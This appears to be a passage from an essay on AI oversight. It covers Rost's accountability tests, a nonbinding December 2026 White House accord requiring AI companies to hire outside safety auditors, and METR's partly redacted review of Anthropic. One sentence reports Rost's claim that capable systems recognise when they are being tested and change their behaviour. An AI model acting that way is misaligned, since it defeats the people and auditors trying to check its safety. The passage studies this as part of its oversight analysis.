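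He considers the related objection that an authority nobody can understand was bound to fail tests built from democratic theory. He replies that the same tests give varied results for six existing human institutions. This is a fair reply, but those results can't show that the tests are right for an authority so different.

Rost also distinguishes secrecy from incomprehensibility. The sentencing software in his example was a simple statistical model that the company kept secret, so disclosure would have solved much of the problem. Disclosure does not help if people can read every step of the reasoning but cannot follow it. Better tools for interpreting AI systems might let people check some reasoning that seems incomprehensible.

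The companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), applies the tests to six arrangements, including sentencing software, US regulation of medical devices and AI companies' voluntary commitments. Rost concludes that disclosure works less well as the gap grows, because the most capable systems can recognise when people are testing them and change their behaviour. The pattern is plausible but tentative, partly because Rost made all 36 ratings himself. The most capable systems are also subject to some of the weakest rules, so the six cases can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of weak rules.

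### The auditors of December 2026

Secrecy is a simpler problem that still affects oversight of the leading AI companies. In October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic in early December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

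The meeting produced the first dates for an accord that the six companies had signed in September. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until December 31 to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for the companies' controls and reviews by their boards are due in January. The companies therefore have to choose their auditors before they have agreed on the standards the auditors will use.

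Outside auditors could find problems that a company's own staff have missed or chosen not to report. However, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal reports that it contains no penalties for missing a deadline. The companies would face more scrutiny than before but, unlike a central bank, no formal consequences. A bad audit might still embarrass a company, or worry its investors if they learned of it.

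When METR reviewed Anthropic, it saw the company's internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so everyone else had to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Nothing suggests that the evidence was too hard for people to understand, since METR's staff understood it well enough to rely on it.

Anthropic may have had a good reason for the redactions, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. Companies in other industries show such secrets to a regulator. Drug companies, for example, must give the US Food and Drug Administration evidence that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it, and the agency keeps their trade secrets confidential. Its staff can ask for more data and refuse approval if they don't get it, a power the accord doesn't give any auditor.
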